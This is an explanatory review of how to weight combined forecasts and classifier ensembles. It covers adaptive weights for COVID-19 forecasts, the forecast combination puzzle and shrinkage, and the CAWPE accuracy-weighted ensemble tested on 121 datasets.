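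The weights are recalculated from scratch for each chunk, so they can't concentrate on one member over time. The chunks are also large enough to keep noise down. With 1,000 cases, the measured accuracy of an 80% accurate classifier has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Wang, Fan and colleagues prove that such an ensemble is at least as accurate as a single classifier trained on the same chunks, if the members' errors are independent and unbiased. The proof doesn't compare the ensemble with an equally weighted one.

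Kolter and Maloof's method builds on weighted majority. It halves a member's weight after a mistake, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and removes members whose weight falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.01 in one test. When the ensemble as a whole is wrong, it adds a new member with a weight of 1. They tested it on an artificial stream of 120 examples in which the rule for the right answer changed after every 40. By the end of each stretch, it was almost as accurate as a classifier that learned from scratch after each change. On 26 datasets without such changes, it did no better than a single classifier.

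Bonab and Can (2017), in *GOOWE*, kept the ensemble the same and changed only how it combined votes, comparing a majority vote, the weights from both of these methods, and their own tuned weights, which they fit jointly. On streams without drift, their weights did not perform meaningfully differently from a majority vote. With drift, their weights had an advantage, which they attribute to a faster reaction. This supports weighting for streams that change, though the weights that did best were tuned, and Bonab and Can designed them.

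### Adaptive weights for COVID-19 forecasts

Epidemics are a natural test for adaptive weights, because a model that works while cases are rising may fail at the peak. In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026), Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues combined ten models of daily US cases over three waves in 2020 and 2021. They fitted the models either to the last 10 days or to a growing record of 30 to 80 days, and forecast 5 to 30 days ahead, for a total of 12 settings.

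They compared three adaptive rules with an unweighted average and with weights in inverse proportion to each model's past score:

- **EXP3** is a relative of Hedge that picks one model at random each day and raises its weight according to how well it did.
- **ε-greedy** picks the model with the lowest total error so far, except for a share ε of days on which it picks at random. A model's weight is the share of days on which the rule picked it.
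- **UCB** picks the model with the lowest average error, with a bonus for models it has rarely picked, and sets the weights in the same way as ε-greedy.

Each rule has two versions. One averages the models' forecasts using the weights, and the other draws one model at random for each day, using the weights as probabilities. The main measure was the weighted interval score, which penalises forecast ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome, so lower scores are better.

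| Method | Mean interval score | Typical error of the central forecast | Outcomes inside the 95% range | Settings with a better interval score than the unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, random draw | 24,439 | 42,718 | 90.8% | 6 of 12 |
| EXP3, weighted average | 24,773 | 41,817 | 81.8% | 9 of 12 |
| ε-greedy, random draw | 24,898 | 43,747 | 89.8% | 5 of 12 |
| Inverse past score | 24,915 | 40,029 | 75.8% | 6 of 12 |
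| Best single model | 25,152 | 37,794 | 52.6% | 6 of 12 |
| Unweighted average | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76.3% | – |

The best adaptive rule improved the mean interval score by 3.7% over the unweighted average and by 1.9% over the inverse-score weights, but its central forecasts were 3.6% worse than the unweighted average's. The inverse-score weights improved on the unweighted average by 1.8% on the interval score and 2.9% on the central forecast, but their interval score was better in only half the settings.

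Much of the adaptive rules' gain may have little to do with past errors. Drawing one model at random instead of averaging all ten gives wider ranges, because the ranges then reflect how much the models disagree. Karami and colleagues tested an ε of 1, which ignores past errors and picks every model at random. The random-draw version with this setting scored 24,642, 2.9% better than the unweighted average. An ε of 0.5, which does use past errors, did better, at 23,850, but this was the best of 30 settings they tried. Their standard formula for ε also gives 1 in the 10-day windows, so the ε-greedy rule ignored the models' past errors in half of the 12 settings.

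The best method also depended on the length of the record. With 10-day windows, a single simple model had the best interval score in all six settings. With 30 to 80 days, the weighted-average version of EXP3 had the best score in three of the six, though in one of them it was only slightly better than the unweighted average (7,239 against 7,246). The weighted-average version of UCB did worst of the adaptive rules, at 26,306. Differences in squared error were much larger than its bonus for rarely picked models, so with longer records it mostly favored the model with the lowest error so far.

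Karami and colleagues based the adaptive weights on how well each model reproduced the days it was fitted to, because refitting the models on even shorter windows would have made them unstable. Such scores favour flexible models, just as training-set accuracy does for classifiers. The study also used final case counts, whereas forecasters at the time, such as the teams in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, had only figures that health authorities later revised. Revisions affect the most recent days most, and a short window relies on those days.

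## Why does a simple average of forecasts so often beat estimated weights?

Bates and Granger gave economic forecasters several ways to compute weights in 1969, but many forecasters still take a simple average. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*, note that Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts, appears to use one too. A simple average often does better than estimated weights, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle.

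### From past errors to weights

For forecasts of quantities, tuned weights are usually the set that sums to one and gives the combined forecast the smallest error variance. If every forecaster is right on average, any such combination is too, and its mean squared error equals that variance. With two forecasters whose errors have variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the best weight on the first is:

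w = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

The covariance is the correlation between the two errors multiplied by both standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues list the main alternatives:

- Inverse-error weights are proportional to 1/MSE, where MSE is a forecaster's past mean squared error. They ignore the covariances, and they are the best weights if the errors are uncorrelated.
- A more general version uses 1/MSE^k. Setting k to 0 gives equal weights, and a large k gives nearly all the weight to the best forecaster.
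- Discounting old errors to allow for drift works with both inverse-error weights and the covariance formula.
- Regression predicts past outcomes from past forecasts and uses the coefficients as weights. If the coefficients must sum to one and there is no constant term, the result is identical to the covariance formula.

Granger and Ramanathan, who proposed the regression method in 1984, preferred to drop both restrictions. A constant term can correct for forecasters who are always too high or too low. But *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) explains that weights that don't sum to one can make the combined forecast's errors correlated from one period to the next.

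Bates and Granger doubted that anyone could estimate the correlations well enough to use them. According to Wang and colleagues, later studies with more series and more forecasters supported this doubt, finding that combinations that ignored correlations did better than those designed to account for them.

### Two forecasters

Suppose two people forecast inflation, both are right on average, and their errors have variances of 1 and 1.5. The table shows the error variance of the combined forecast for two possible correlations between their errors.

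| Weights | Weight on the better forecaster | Error variance, uncorrelated | Error variance, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.115 |
| Inverse error | 0.60 | 0.600 | 1.070 |
| Inverse error with k = 2 | 0.69 | 0.621 | 1.039 |
| Best possible | 0.60 if uncorrelated, 0.96 at 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Better forecaster alone | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, inverse-error weights are the best possible, but they improve on the simple average by only 4%. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights improve on it by 10%, while inverse-error weights still improve on it by only 4%. Getting the rest of the improvement requires knowing the correlation.

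At that correlation, the second forecaster's error is almost exactly the first forecaster's error plus noise, so the second forecast adds almost no new information. The best weight on it is therefore close to zero, and averaging the two forecasts is worse than using the better one alone.

The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is hard to estimate from a short record. With 13 past periods and a true correlation of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10. If the estimate is 0.9, the formula gives the better forecaster a weight of 1.35 and the other a weight of −0.35. The combined forecast has an error variance of 1.079, which is higher than the 1.070 from inverse-error weights that ignore the correlation. An estimate of 0.7 would do less harm, with weights of 0.82 and 0.18 and a variance of 1.010.

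Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that one of the two weights becomes negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger one. Here that limit is 0.816, so a small overestimate of the correlation is enough to make a weight negative.

### The record of the simple average

In the first of Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, which used 1,001 series, a simple average beat the individual methods. Stock and Watson, who named the forecast combination puzzle, found in 2004 that the average was among the best ways to combine forecasts of output growth in seven countries. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019) also cites a 2013 study of professional forecasters in which some complicated methods looked promising, but their advantage over the average became unclear once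 the data included the financial crisis.

The M4 competition, with 100,000 series, gave a more mixed result. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination ranked third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models ranked sixth for point forecasts. But the top three entries all learned from the whole dataset instead of treating each series separately. The runner-up, FFORMA, used 42 features of each series to decide how to weight nine standard forecasting models.

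FFORMA tunes its weights by learning from many thousands of series how a series' features relate to the best weights. This greatly reduces the estimation error compared with tuning to one short history. The competition doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, though, because the entries also differed in the models they combined.

### What estimating a weight costs

The usual derivation of the best weights ignores estimation error. Claeskens and colleagues work out what this error does to the combined forecast. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts it multiplies, its effect is to add this amount to the error variance:

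variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts

In the uncorrelated example, the difference between the two forecasts has a variance of 2.5. The best weights reduce the error variance by only 0.025 compared with the average, so a standard error of 0.1 in the weight cancels the gain. Regression needs about 24 periods to estimate the weight that precisely, or 24 years for annual forecasts.

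At a correlation of 0.8, the weight is harder to estimate, with a standard error of about 0.28 after 24 periods. But a wrong weight also adds less error, because the two forecasts are so similar that the variance of their difference is only 0.54. Fitted weights start to beat the average after about nine periods.

Estimation error alone therefore can't explain why the average so often beats estimated weights. With only two forecasters, one clearly better than the other, and stable error patterns, fitted weights should soon beat the average. The average's advantage also depends on other conditions, such as having many forecasters or forecasters who are about equally good.

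Claeskens and colleagues tested this by simulating series in which each value depended on the previous two, plus random noise. One forecast used the latest value and the other used the value before it. They estimated the weights from 30 past values and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting.

When the two forecasts were equally accurate, weights that used the covariance had an error variance 3% to 4% higher than the simple average. Inverse-error weights were worse than the simple average by at most 1.2%, and usually by much less. In the setting where the forecasts differed most in accuracy, with error variances of 5.3 and 2.3, the covariance weights beat the simple average by 16% and the inverse-error weights beat it by 14%.

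These results agree with Smith and Wallis's 2009 paper *A simple explanation of the forecast combination puzzle*, which made estimation error the standard explanation. They concluded that a simple average should beat estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. For estimating weights, they recommended leaving out the covariances. In one well-known example, they found that the average's advantage was too small to matter in practice.

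Claeskens and colleagues add that estimated weights can bias the combined forecast even when every forecaster is unbiased, because the weights and the forecasts often come from the same data. In their simulations this bias was negligible, and nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the extra variance of estimating the weights.

### How much is there to gain?

Elliott and Liao approach the puzzle from the other side. Estimation error can only explain it if the best weights have little to offer in the first place, so they ask how large the possible gain is. Let V_avg be the error variance of the simple average and V_best that of the best weights. With m forecasters and T past periods, the expected advantage of fitting the weights by regression is:

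(V_avg − V_best) − V_best × (m − 1)/T

The first part is the gain from using the best weights, and the second is the error added by estimating them. Fitting helps if the gain, as a share of V_best, is larger than (m − 1)/T. This is the most favourable case for regression, since it assumes that the variances and correlations never change. With seven forecasters and 100 past periods, which is 25 years of quarterly forecasts, the gain has to exceed 6%.

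They then looked at forecasts of US GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run since 1968. For each of the 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted the same 40 or so quarters, they compared the simple average with fitted weights. The fitted weights were always more accurate on the data used for fitting, as they must be, but on new data the simple average was more accurate about half the time. Many of the groups share forecasters, so this is much weaker evidence than 6,648 separate tests, but it shows no reliable benefit from fitting.

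The forecasters were also very alike. Elliott and Liao estimated the predictable part of GDP growth and measured how far each forecaster's predictions were from it. These errors were positively correlated for every pair of forecasters, strongly for most pairs, and usually had similar variances within a pair.

Elliott and Liao next simulated forecasters with those two properties, drawing the correlations at random and keeping only cases in which none of the best weights was negative. For seven forecasters, nearly all the gains from using the best weights were smaller than the 6% lost by estimating them from 100 periods. With 200 periods the loss falls to 3%, but about 90% of the gains were still smaller than that.

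The table shows the average error variance in three of their simulations. Each has seven equally accurate forecasters and 100 past periods, and unpredictable shocks contribute a variance of 1.

| Simulated forecasters | Best possible | Fitted by regression | Simple average | Average of a chosen subset | Inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random correlations, no negative best weights | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 | 1.428 |
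| Random correlations, negative best weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 | 1.470 |
| Two independent forecasters, five near-copies | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 | 1.715 |

The simple average wins only in the first row. If the best weights can be negative, there is more to gain from using the correlations, and regression captures enough of that gain to beat the average. The last row is close to the worst case for the average, in which two forecasters make independent errors and the other five nearly duplicate one another. In that case, the best weights are one half on each of the two independent forecasters and zero on the rest.

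Elliott and Liao think the last case is unlikely because people would notice five almost identical forecasts. That is reasonable for a survey of economists but may not hold for ensembles of models built from the same data. The simulations make all the forecasters equally accurate, so inverse-error weights match the average in every row, and the results don't show how those weights perform when accuracy differs.

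### Outcomes that nobody can predict

The gain is also small if most of the error comes from events no forecaster predicted. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, proves that such shared shocks leave the best weights unchanged but reduce the benefit of using them.

We can see this by adding a shared shock with a variance of 4 to the uncorrelated errors of the two inflation forecasters. The best weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. The error variance is now 4.625 for the average and 4.600 for the best weights, a difference of about half a percent. By the formula above, the fitted weights would need 184 periods of data to match the average, compared with 24 before.

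The shared shock also raises the correlation between the two forecasters' errors to 0.76, close to the 0.8 in the earlier example, where the best weights gained 10%. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the possible gain, which depends on how much the forecasters differ apart from the errors they all share.

Elliott simulated three forecasters whose best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. With small shared shocks, the simple average had a mean squared error 26% higher than fitted weights. The difference fell to 7.6% when the standard deviation of the shocks doubled and to 1.9% when it tripled. When it quadrupled, the simple average was slightly better, yet a statistical test still correctly rejected equal weights in 36% of the simulations. A forecaster can therefore have good evidence that the weights should be unequal and still gain nothing by using fitted weights.

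In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained a neural network to forecast simulated series that were mixtures of two standard kinds of time-series model. The network learned the combination rule directly, without the separate steps of fitting the two models and estimating their weights, where errors usually accumulate. It did very well on many real datasets, but its improvement over equal weights was still modest.

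### Changing weights and badly chosen forecasts

If the best weights change over time, regression estimates roughly their average over the whole record, which may not suit the next period. Qian and colleagues simulate a series of 150 periods in which the rule linking each value to earlier ones changes after periods 50 and 100. In simulations like this, the simple average can beat more sophisticated methods. It is less clear how often changing weights explain real results. Elliott points out that many economists blame unstable weights, but few have published tests showing that the weights were unstable.

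Qian and colleagues put more emphasis on which forecasts go into the average. Economists usually discard poor models before combining forecasts, and professional forecasters discard their own poor models before publishing. The remaining forecasts are about equally good, so the best weights are close to equal. The simple average then looks robust because discarding the poor models already did much of the weighting.

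One test adds weak or redundant forecasts to a small group. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent factors and random noise, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the first factor, and the other knows the second.

- Each forecaster alone has an error variance of 2.
- Their simple average has an error variance of 1.5.
- If a third forecaster with no information always predicts the long-run mean, the average of the three has an error variance of 1.89.
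- If the third forecaster copies the second instead, the error variance is 1.56.

The best combination is the sum of the two original forecasts, with a weight of 1 on each. Its error variance is 1, the same as the variance of the noise, and far lower than that of any of these averages. Regression can find these weights if they aren't required to sum to one.

Qian and colleagues also argue that many comparisons use the wrong kind of method for the task. Sometimes one forecaster has the best available model, and a combination can at most match it. In other cases, as with the two factors above, the forecasters have different information, and a combination can beat them all. Methods designed only to match the best forecaster have less to estimate, but they miss the gains in the second case.

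The simulations used 100 observations and scored forecasts on the last 20. They compared the simple average with regression and with AFTER, which cuts a forecaster's weight exponentially as its squared errors accumulate, much as Hedge does. When one forecaster had the right model, AFTER beat the simple average or came very close to it. Regression did worse than the average when the outcome was hard to predict. When each forecaster knew one factor, the average beat AFTER, and regression did best if the factors explained enough of the outcome.

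Selective reporting may also exaggerate how often a simple average wins. Qian and colleagues suggest that researchers expect sophisticated methods to do better, so they are more likely to draw attention to the surprising cases in which a simple average beats them.

### Equal weights in linear prediction

Psychologists had found something similar when predicting outcomes from several measurements instead of several forecasts. Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In his terms, a proper linear model uses regression to find the weights that best fit past data, while an improper one sets them some other way, for example by putting all the measurements on the same scale and adding them up.

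Dawes found that equal-weight models often predicted new cases better than regression, and generally better than expert judgement. In one of his examples, a model predicted how happy couples were with their marriages by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. He thought people are good at judging which measurements matter and whether each counts for or against, but poor at combining them in their heads.

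Equal weights work partly because the exact weights often matter little. Suppose two measurements on the same scale have a correlation of 0.5. A score that adds them equally and a score that counts the first one twice have a correlation of 0.98, so the two scores rank people in almost the same order. If regression estimates the weights from 50 or 100 cases, the errors in its estimates can easily matter more than such a small difference.

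His argument depends on choosing the measurements well, just as the forecasters' average depends on screening. Equal weights cannot correct for a measurement that is mostly noise or one whose direction we got wrong.

### Between equal and fitted weights

Forecasters don't have to choose between the two extremes. They can apply shrinkage to the fitted weights:

weight = s × equal weight + (1 − s) × fitted weight

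Setting s = 1 gives the simple average, and s = 0 gives the fitted weights. In the uncorrelated example with two forecasters and 24 past periods, both have an expected error variance of 0.625. Setting s = 0.5 lowers it to 0.6125, which is half the improvement that knowing the best weights would bring. This introduces a small bias, since the average weight on the better forecaster is 0.55 instead of 0.60, but it halves the standard error of that weight.

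The right amount of shrinkage depends on how different the forecasters are, which we don't know, and a badly chosen s can lose part of the benefit. In Elliott and Liao's simulations, shrinkage mostly stayed close to the average. In the first row of the table, shrinkage scored 1.426 and the average scored 1.427. In the last row, where the average does badly, shrinkage scored 1.689 and regression 1.596.

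Forbidding negative weights is another form of shrinkage. Zou and colleagues explain that it has the same effect as reducing the estimated covariances of the forecasters who would otherwise get negative weights. In the example where the estimated correlation was 0.9 instead of 0.8, this rule would change the weights from 1.35 and −0.35 to 1 and 0 and reduce the error variance from 1.079 to 1.000. Wang and colleagues cite comparisons in which regression with non-negative weights was at least as accurate as the simple average and better than other kinds of regression.

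A third option is to average only some of the forecasters, with equal weights. Elliott and Liao try every subset of three or more and keep the one whose average did best in the past. When five of the seven forecasters were near-copies, this gave an error variance of 1.528, against 1.715 for the full average. When the correlations were random, it did worse than the full average, with an error variance of 1.464 against 1.427, because the subset with the best record had often just been lucky. Wang and colleagues describe a simpler approach, which screens out forecasts that do worse than a basic benchmark and pairs whose errors are highly correlated.

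Qian and colleagues instead treat the simple average as one more forecaster. They combine the forecasts in three ways, by simple average, AFTER and regression, and then use AFTER again to weight the three results by their past errors. In their simulations, the final forecast stayed close to AFTER's when one forecaster had the right model, to regression's when there was a lot to gain from combining, and to the simple average when regression was too noisy. They also prove that the final forecast's average error exceeds that of the best of the three by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the record of past errors grows.

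### Two recent wins for weights

A weather study shows that estimated weights can beat a simple average even with a short record. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) forecast the date of the first hard freeze of autumn at 103 places in and around Norway. They combined a long-range forecast issued on 1 September with a shorter-range one issued on 30 September. Each gives a probability for every possible date, and the combined forecast is a weighted average of those probabilities.

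The weight for each place and each year from 1999 to 2018 was estimated from the other 19 years. The table shows the average score, which measures how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted average, one estimated weight | 0.0723 |
| Equal weights | 0.0747 |
| Long-range forecast alone | 0.0748 |
| Past freeze dates only | 0.0753 |
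| Combinations with three estimated parameters | 0.0760 and 0.0762 |
| Shorter-range forecast alone | 0.0854 |

The estimated weight improved on equal weights by about 3%, while equal weights were hardly better than the long-range forecast alone. Conditions were good for weighting because there was only one weight to estimate and the two sources had different strengths in different places. The long-range forecast got more weight on the coast, where the first freeze often comes after the shorter-range forecast has ended, and the shorter-range forecast got more inland and in the north, where it freezes early.

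The combinations with three parameters did worse than the long-range forecast alone, which Cunen and colleagues attribute to the small number of years. These scores are for forecasts already corrected for known biases. Without that correction, the estimated weight still beat equal weights, scoring 0.0837 against 0.0918, but both did worse than using past freeze dates alone.

In simulations with 20 years of data and two equally informative sources, every combination tested beat both sources. But when one source was much less informative than the other, the combinations generally did worse than the better source alone. Equal weights did especially badly when one source was biased or much weaker than the other.

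Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, combine past accuracy with the forecasts people are making now. Their method starts from a set of weights based on past performance. It then looks for new weights that stay close to these but give less weight to forecasts far from the rest of the group. In one version, the weights minimise:

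Σ wᵢ² × (forecast − group average)² + λ × Σ (wᵢ − past weight)²

Here wᵢ is the new weight of forecaster i, and a larger λ keeps the new weights closer to the past weights. Suppose three people forecast inflation of 2%, 2% and 5%, and λ is 1. If their past weights are equal, the new weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17, and the combined forecast is 2.5% instead of the simple average of 3%. If the person forecasting 5% has the best record and a past weight of 0.5, their new weight is 0.21 and the combined forecast is 2.6%.

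Su and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of Walmart's sales and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where people join and leave the panel. On both, it beat the simple average, methods that used only past accuracy, methods that used only current forecasts, and a machine-learning method. It performed consistently well when past accuracy and current forecasts had similar influence on the weights. Its advantage over the simple average may come partly from giving less weight to extreme forecasts, not only from using past accuracy. Trimmed averages also limit the influence of extreme forecasts, by dropping the highest and lowest, and they need no track record.

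## Do error-rate weights beat equal and tuned weights in machine-learning ensembles?

Economic forecasters often have only a few dozen past periods to learn weights from. Machine-learning researchers usually have hundreds or thousands of labelled cases, and can test a scheme on a hundred datasets. They can also train very different kinds of classifier on the same problem. These conditions should improve both error-rate weights and tuned weights relative to equal weights.

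### The rival schemes

The schemes below mostly start from the same material, which is each member's verdicts or probabilities on cases it was not trained on.

- Picking the best keeps the member with the highest measured accuracy and ignores the rest.
- A majority vote counts every verdict equally.
- An accuracy-weighted vote gives each verdict a weight that depends on the member's accuracy. Large and colleagues use the accuracy itself, while Kuncheva and Rodríguez use the log-odds weight.
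- Class-by-class weights give each member a separate weight for each class.
- Naive Bayes combination is the confusion-matrix rule from earlier, which also takes account of which classes each member confuses.
- Stacking trains a further model on the members' outputs. The common linear version fits one regression per class, which predicts whether a case belongs to that class.
- Greedy ensemble selection starts with nothing and repeatedly adds whichever member most improves the ensemble on held-out cases. It can pick the same member several times.

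Stacking and greedy selection produce tuned weights because they evaluate how the members perform together. In *HAPEns*, Maier and Purucker (2026) call greedy selection the de facto standard in systems that build models automatically, such as Auto-sklearn and AutoGluon. Greedy selection weights each member by its share of the total picks.

A small example shows how this differs from weighting by error rates. The table gives the probability each of three members assigned to the right class on three held-out cases from a two-class problem. The loss is the average squared gap between that probability and 1.

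| Member | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.170 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.190 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.224 |

Greedy selection picks A first. Averaging A with B would raise the loss to 0.178, since B fails on the same case as A, but averaging A with C lowers it to 0.129. The procedure therefore adds C, although C is the worst member on its own. The next three picks are A, C and A, which gives weights of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for C and 0 for B. The combined probabilities are then 0.70, 0.72 and 0.54, so the ensemble gets all three cases right.

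Error-rate weights favour B over C, because B is right on two cases and C on only one. With accuracy raised to the fourth power, A and B get 48% of the weight each and C gets 3%, and the ensemble assigns a probability of only 0.32 to the right answer on case 3. Greedy selection scores perfectly on these three cases, but it fitted its weights to them, so its score is little evidence of how it would do on a fourth case.

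### Which voting rule wins on real data?

The more detailed voting rules are better in theory but have more parameters to estimate. Kuncheva and Rodríguez tested this on 73 real datasets, training their decision trees on half of the training data and using the other half to estimate the weights. A majority vote, log-odds weights and naive Bayes all averaged about 83.0% accuracy, while class-by-class weights averaged 82.6%. The only significant difference they report between two rules is that naive Bayes beat class-by-class weights.

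The rules differed much more on some datasets than on average. On a dataset of 990 spoken vowels with 11 equally common classes, naive Bayes was right 85.3% of the time and each of the other three rules 80.4%. On a heart-disease dataset with 123 patients, a majority vote was right 93.2% of the time, while naive Bayes and class-by-class weights were each right 84.3% of the time. Only about eight of those patients were in the rarer class, which left about four for estimating each tree's accuracy on that class.

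Kuncheva and Rodríguez calculate that using naive Bayes for datasets with more than three classes and log-odds weights for the rest would have averaged 83.33%. They chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so this combination would probably do worse on new datasets.

### Five classifiers on 121 datasets

Those ensembles contained only decision trees. The fullest direct test of error-rate weights on different kinds of classifier is the 2019 study by Large and colleagues. Their scheme is called CAWPE, for cross-validation accuracy weighted probabilistic ensemble. It works as follows:

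1. Estimate each classifier's accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation on the training data.
2. Raise that accuracy to the fourth power to get the classifier's weight.
3. Retrain each classifier on all the training data.
4. For a new case, average the classifiers' probabilities using the weights, and pick the class with the highest result.

The study used 121 public datasets and split each one at random into equal training and test halves 30 times. One ensemble combined five simple classifiers: logistic regression, a decision tree, a linear support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. The other combined five stronger ones, including a random forest and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence. Every weighting scheme used the same trained classifiers and the same cross-validation results.

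The table shows each scheme's average rank on error among the ten schemes tested, where 1 is best, and its average error rate.

| Scheme | Rank, simple classifiers | Error, simple | Rank, strong classifiers | Error, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAWPE | 4.12 | 18.4% | 3.99 | 17.4% |
| Stacking, linear | 4.55 | 19.5% | 5.20 | 19.0% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 4.96 | 19.2% | 4.44 | 17.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 5.17 | 19.3% | 5.24 | 18.3% |
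| Greedy selection | 5.24 | 19.0% | 5.01 | 17.6% |
| Majority vote | 5.50 | 19.5% | 4.89 | 17.6% |
| Class-by-class weights | 5.86 | 19.5% | 5.30 | 17.7% |
| Picking the best | 8.00 | – | 7.52 | – |

With the simple classifiers, CAWPE ranked first and was significantly better than every scheme except linear stacking. With the strong classifiers, it ranked first again but was not significantly better than the accuracy-weighted vote or the majority vote. Its average error was only 0.2 percentage points lower than the majority vote's.

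Stacking came second with the simple classifiers, but its average error was no lower than the majority vote's. It probably did slightly better than the vote on many datasets and much worse on a few, as expected of a method that fits many weights. Two more elaborate kinds of stacking did worse than the basic kind. The collection suits simple schemes because many of its datasets are tiny, the smallest having ten cases. Large and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also designed the winning scheme, although they fixed its settings beforehand.

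On balanced error, which counts every class equally however rare it is, naive Bayes ranked slightly ahead of CAWPE with both sets of classifiers.

The result doesn't depend on these particular classifiers. Large and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of five from 22 classifiers. CAWPE was significantly more accurate than the best single member in 143 of the sets and never significantly worse. Some of the sets mixed very good classifiers with poor ones.

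### The exponent

CAWPE weights each classifier by accuracy^α, with α set to 4. When α is 0, every classifier counts equally. As α rises, the more accurate classifiers count for more, and at infinity only the most accurate one counts. The table shows how α affects five classifiers with accuracies of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70.

| Exponent | Weight of the best classifier | Weight of the worst classifier |
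|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 31% | 11% |
| 7 | 39% | 7% |
| 15 | 59% | 1% |
| Infinity | 100% | 0% |

Weighting classifiers by accuracy with an exponent of 1 hardly differs from weighting them equally. An exponent of 4 gives weights close to log-odds weights for classifiers in this range. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 gets about 1.60 times the weight of one with an accuracy of 0.8, compared with 1.59 times under log-odds weighting.

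When Large and colleagues changed the exponent from 1 to 4, accuracy improved on 86 datasets and fell on 28. The biggest gain was 4.5 percentage points and the biggest loss was 1.7. They chose 4 fairly arbitrarily and later found that accuracy on test data usually peaked at an exponent of about 5 to 7 before levelling off or falling. An earlier draft, *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017), reported a peak at about 7.

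When weights are accuracies raised to a power, a high exponent magnifies errors in the accuracy estimates. In *Mixing hetero- and homogeneous models in weighted ensembles*, Large and Bagnall compared cross-validated accuracy with test accuracy for the five simple classifiers on 39 datasets. The gap had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, part of which comes from noise in the test results. If a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% is estimated at 83.9%, its weight is 21% too high at an exponent of 4 and about twice the correct value at an exponent of 15.

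If the best exponent varies between datasets, tuning it for each one might help. Large and colleagues tried whole numbers from 0 to 15, plus infinity, and kept the one with the best cross-validated result. Several exponents often tied. When they chose the smallest of these, the tuned version ranked slightly ahead of a fixed exponent of 4 in one of four comparisons and behind it in the other three. Breaking ties at random was always worse. Results on the training data tended to overstate how well high exponents would do, so tuning favoured them.

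### Weights or probabilities?

CAWPE differs from a majority vote because it weights the members, and because it averages their probabilities instead of counting their votes. Large and colleagues separated these effects by testing all six combinations with the simple classifiers. The table shows each combination's average accuracy rank among the six.

| Exponent | Combining verdicts | Combining probabilities |
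|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 4.28 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 3.78 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 3.48 | 2.51 |

Averaging probabilities instead of taking a majority vote improves the rank by 0.38, and weighting the votes with an exponent of 4 improves it by 0.80. Doing both improves it by 1.77, more than the two gains combined. One likely reason is that weighting the votes of a few similar classifiers often leaves the outcome unchanged, as shown earlier. When probabilities are averaged, a small change in the weights can change the result in a close case.

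If the aim is to rank cases, such as listing the loans most likely to default, using probabilities instead of votes matters more than the choice of weights. On a standard measure of ranking quality, an equal-weight average of probabilities did much better (average rank 2.72, where lower is better) than votes weighted with an exponent of 4 (4.45). Five votes can produce only a few different totals, so many cases tie.

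Both changes also helped HIVE-COTE, an ensemble for time series such as heart traces. Its five parts each describe the series in a different way, and it originally combined them with an accuracy-weighted vote. Switching to CAWPE raised its average accuracy on 85 datasets from 85.97% to 87.16%. This test is less independent than the one on the 121 datasets, because Large and colleagues settled on the fourth power while developing HIVE-COTE. *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time-series classifiers, still describes this first version of HIVE-COTE as using CAWPE to combine its parts.

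### Small and large training sets

The simplest way to use past error rates is to pick the classifier with the lowest one. Large and colleagues compared this method with CAWPE across training sets of different sizes, leaving out three datasets on which the two tied.

| Training cases | Datasets | CAWPE more accurate | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 28 | 21 | 1.49 points |
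| 101–500 | 46 | 36 | 0.71 points |
| 501–1,000 | 12 | 11 | 1.51 points |
| 1,001–5,000 | 23 | 11 | 0.16 points |
| Over 5,000 | 9 | 2 | 0.02 points |

With 50 training cases, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, so the member with the highest measured accuracy is often not the best one. When that happens, CAWPE loses less accuracy than picking a single member, because it keeps all five members. With 5,000 cases the standard error is about 0.6 points, and the member with the highest measured accuracy usually is the best one. Even then, combining the members loses almost no accuracy.

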